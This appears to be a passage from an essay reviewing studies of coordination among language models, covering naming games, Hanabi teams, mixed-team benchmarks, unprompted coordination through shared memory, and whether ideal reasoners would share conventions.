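When naming a car maker, nearly all the models said Toyota, whether or not they were trying to coordinate. When naming an athlete, trying to coordinate made them match less often. Answering freely, 68% named LeBron James, but when they tried to coordinate, their answers split mainly between James and Lionel Messi. The models may have set aside their usual answer to reason about which athlete was most famous, and reached different conclusions. The models' agreement on Toyota did not extend to people, who preferred Ford. A person and a model who were both trying to coordinate on a car maker would match only about 23% of the time.

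Results from more complicated games give this reading some support. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. In the older Hanabi research, separately trained agents did much worse with each other than with the partners they had trained with. Language models can presumably interpret an unfamiliar player's hints by drawing on their knowledge of how people use language and play the game.

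The other reading is that systems built independently have different conventions. The results from Cat and Dog support this, as does the better coordination within model families. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found that models scored lower on coordination in mixed teams than in teams of their own copies, although the mixed teams usually did better on the basic tasks. The loss was small, at 1.3 to 3 percentage points in four of the six teams. Adding a strong model did not improve its teammates' coordination.

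Models also differ in whether they try to communicate at all. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave pairs of agents a store that both could read and write to, but did not ask them to coordinate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials and its much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 45 of 49. Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in all 40 trials, while the more advanced Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50, although the two ran with different effort settings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not coordinate in any of its 50 trials. The results varied mainly with whether agents wrote anything in the store.

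The two readings are compatible, because shared text can supply a convention only where it favours one answer. It apparently favours one for car makers, but not for what a light means when an animal is behind a wall. Models have surely read many times that an even split is fair, so two of them may well both demand 50 in the demand game. But when one player can use at most 50 of the 100 units, the text contains good arguments for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and further training by each developer could tip its model towards one or the other.

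Shared training can also make coordination worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can produce worse results for the group when resources are scarce, and notes earlier evidence that similarly trained agents converge on correlated strategies. Agents do badly when their similar strategies send them all to the same scarce resource. Two bold negotiators who learned from the same examples to ask for 60 would also clash.

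### From current models to ideal reasoners

Current models fail partly through mistakes that an ideal reasoner would not make, such as paying for protection that costs more than it is worth, so their failures do not show that ideal reasoners would fail. Their successes are equally hard to generalize, because two models that coordinate by both answering "Toyota" are relying on a shared habit. Ideal reasoners from different backgrounds might not share one, and experiments with copies of one model do not test the effect of such differences.

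Even if coordination improved steadily with model size, the cause would be unclear, because larger models may have absorbed more of the same text as well as become better at reasoning. A more informative experiment would hold the agents' ability fixed and change only whether they share a rule. Stastny and colleagues come closest to this. Their agents had similar ability and full knowledge of each other's rewards, and scored 0.95 when both valued equality and 0.12 in the worst mismatch.

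Those agents were much simpler than ideal reasoners, which would notice that a partner was following a different principle and could reconsider their own. But two ideal reasoners would still have to settle which of them should switch.
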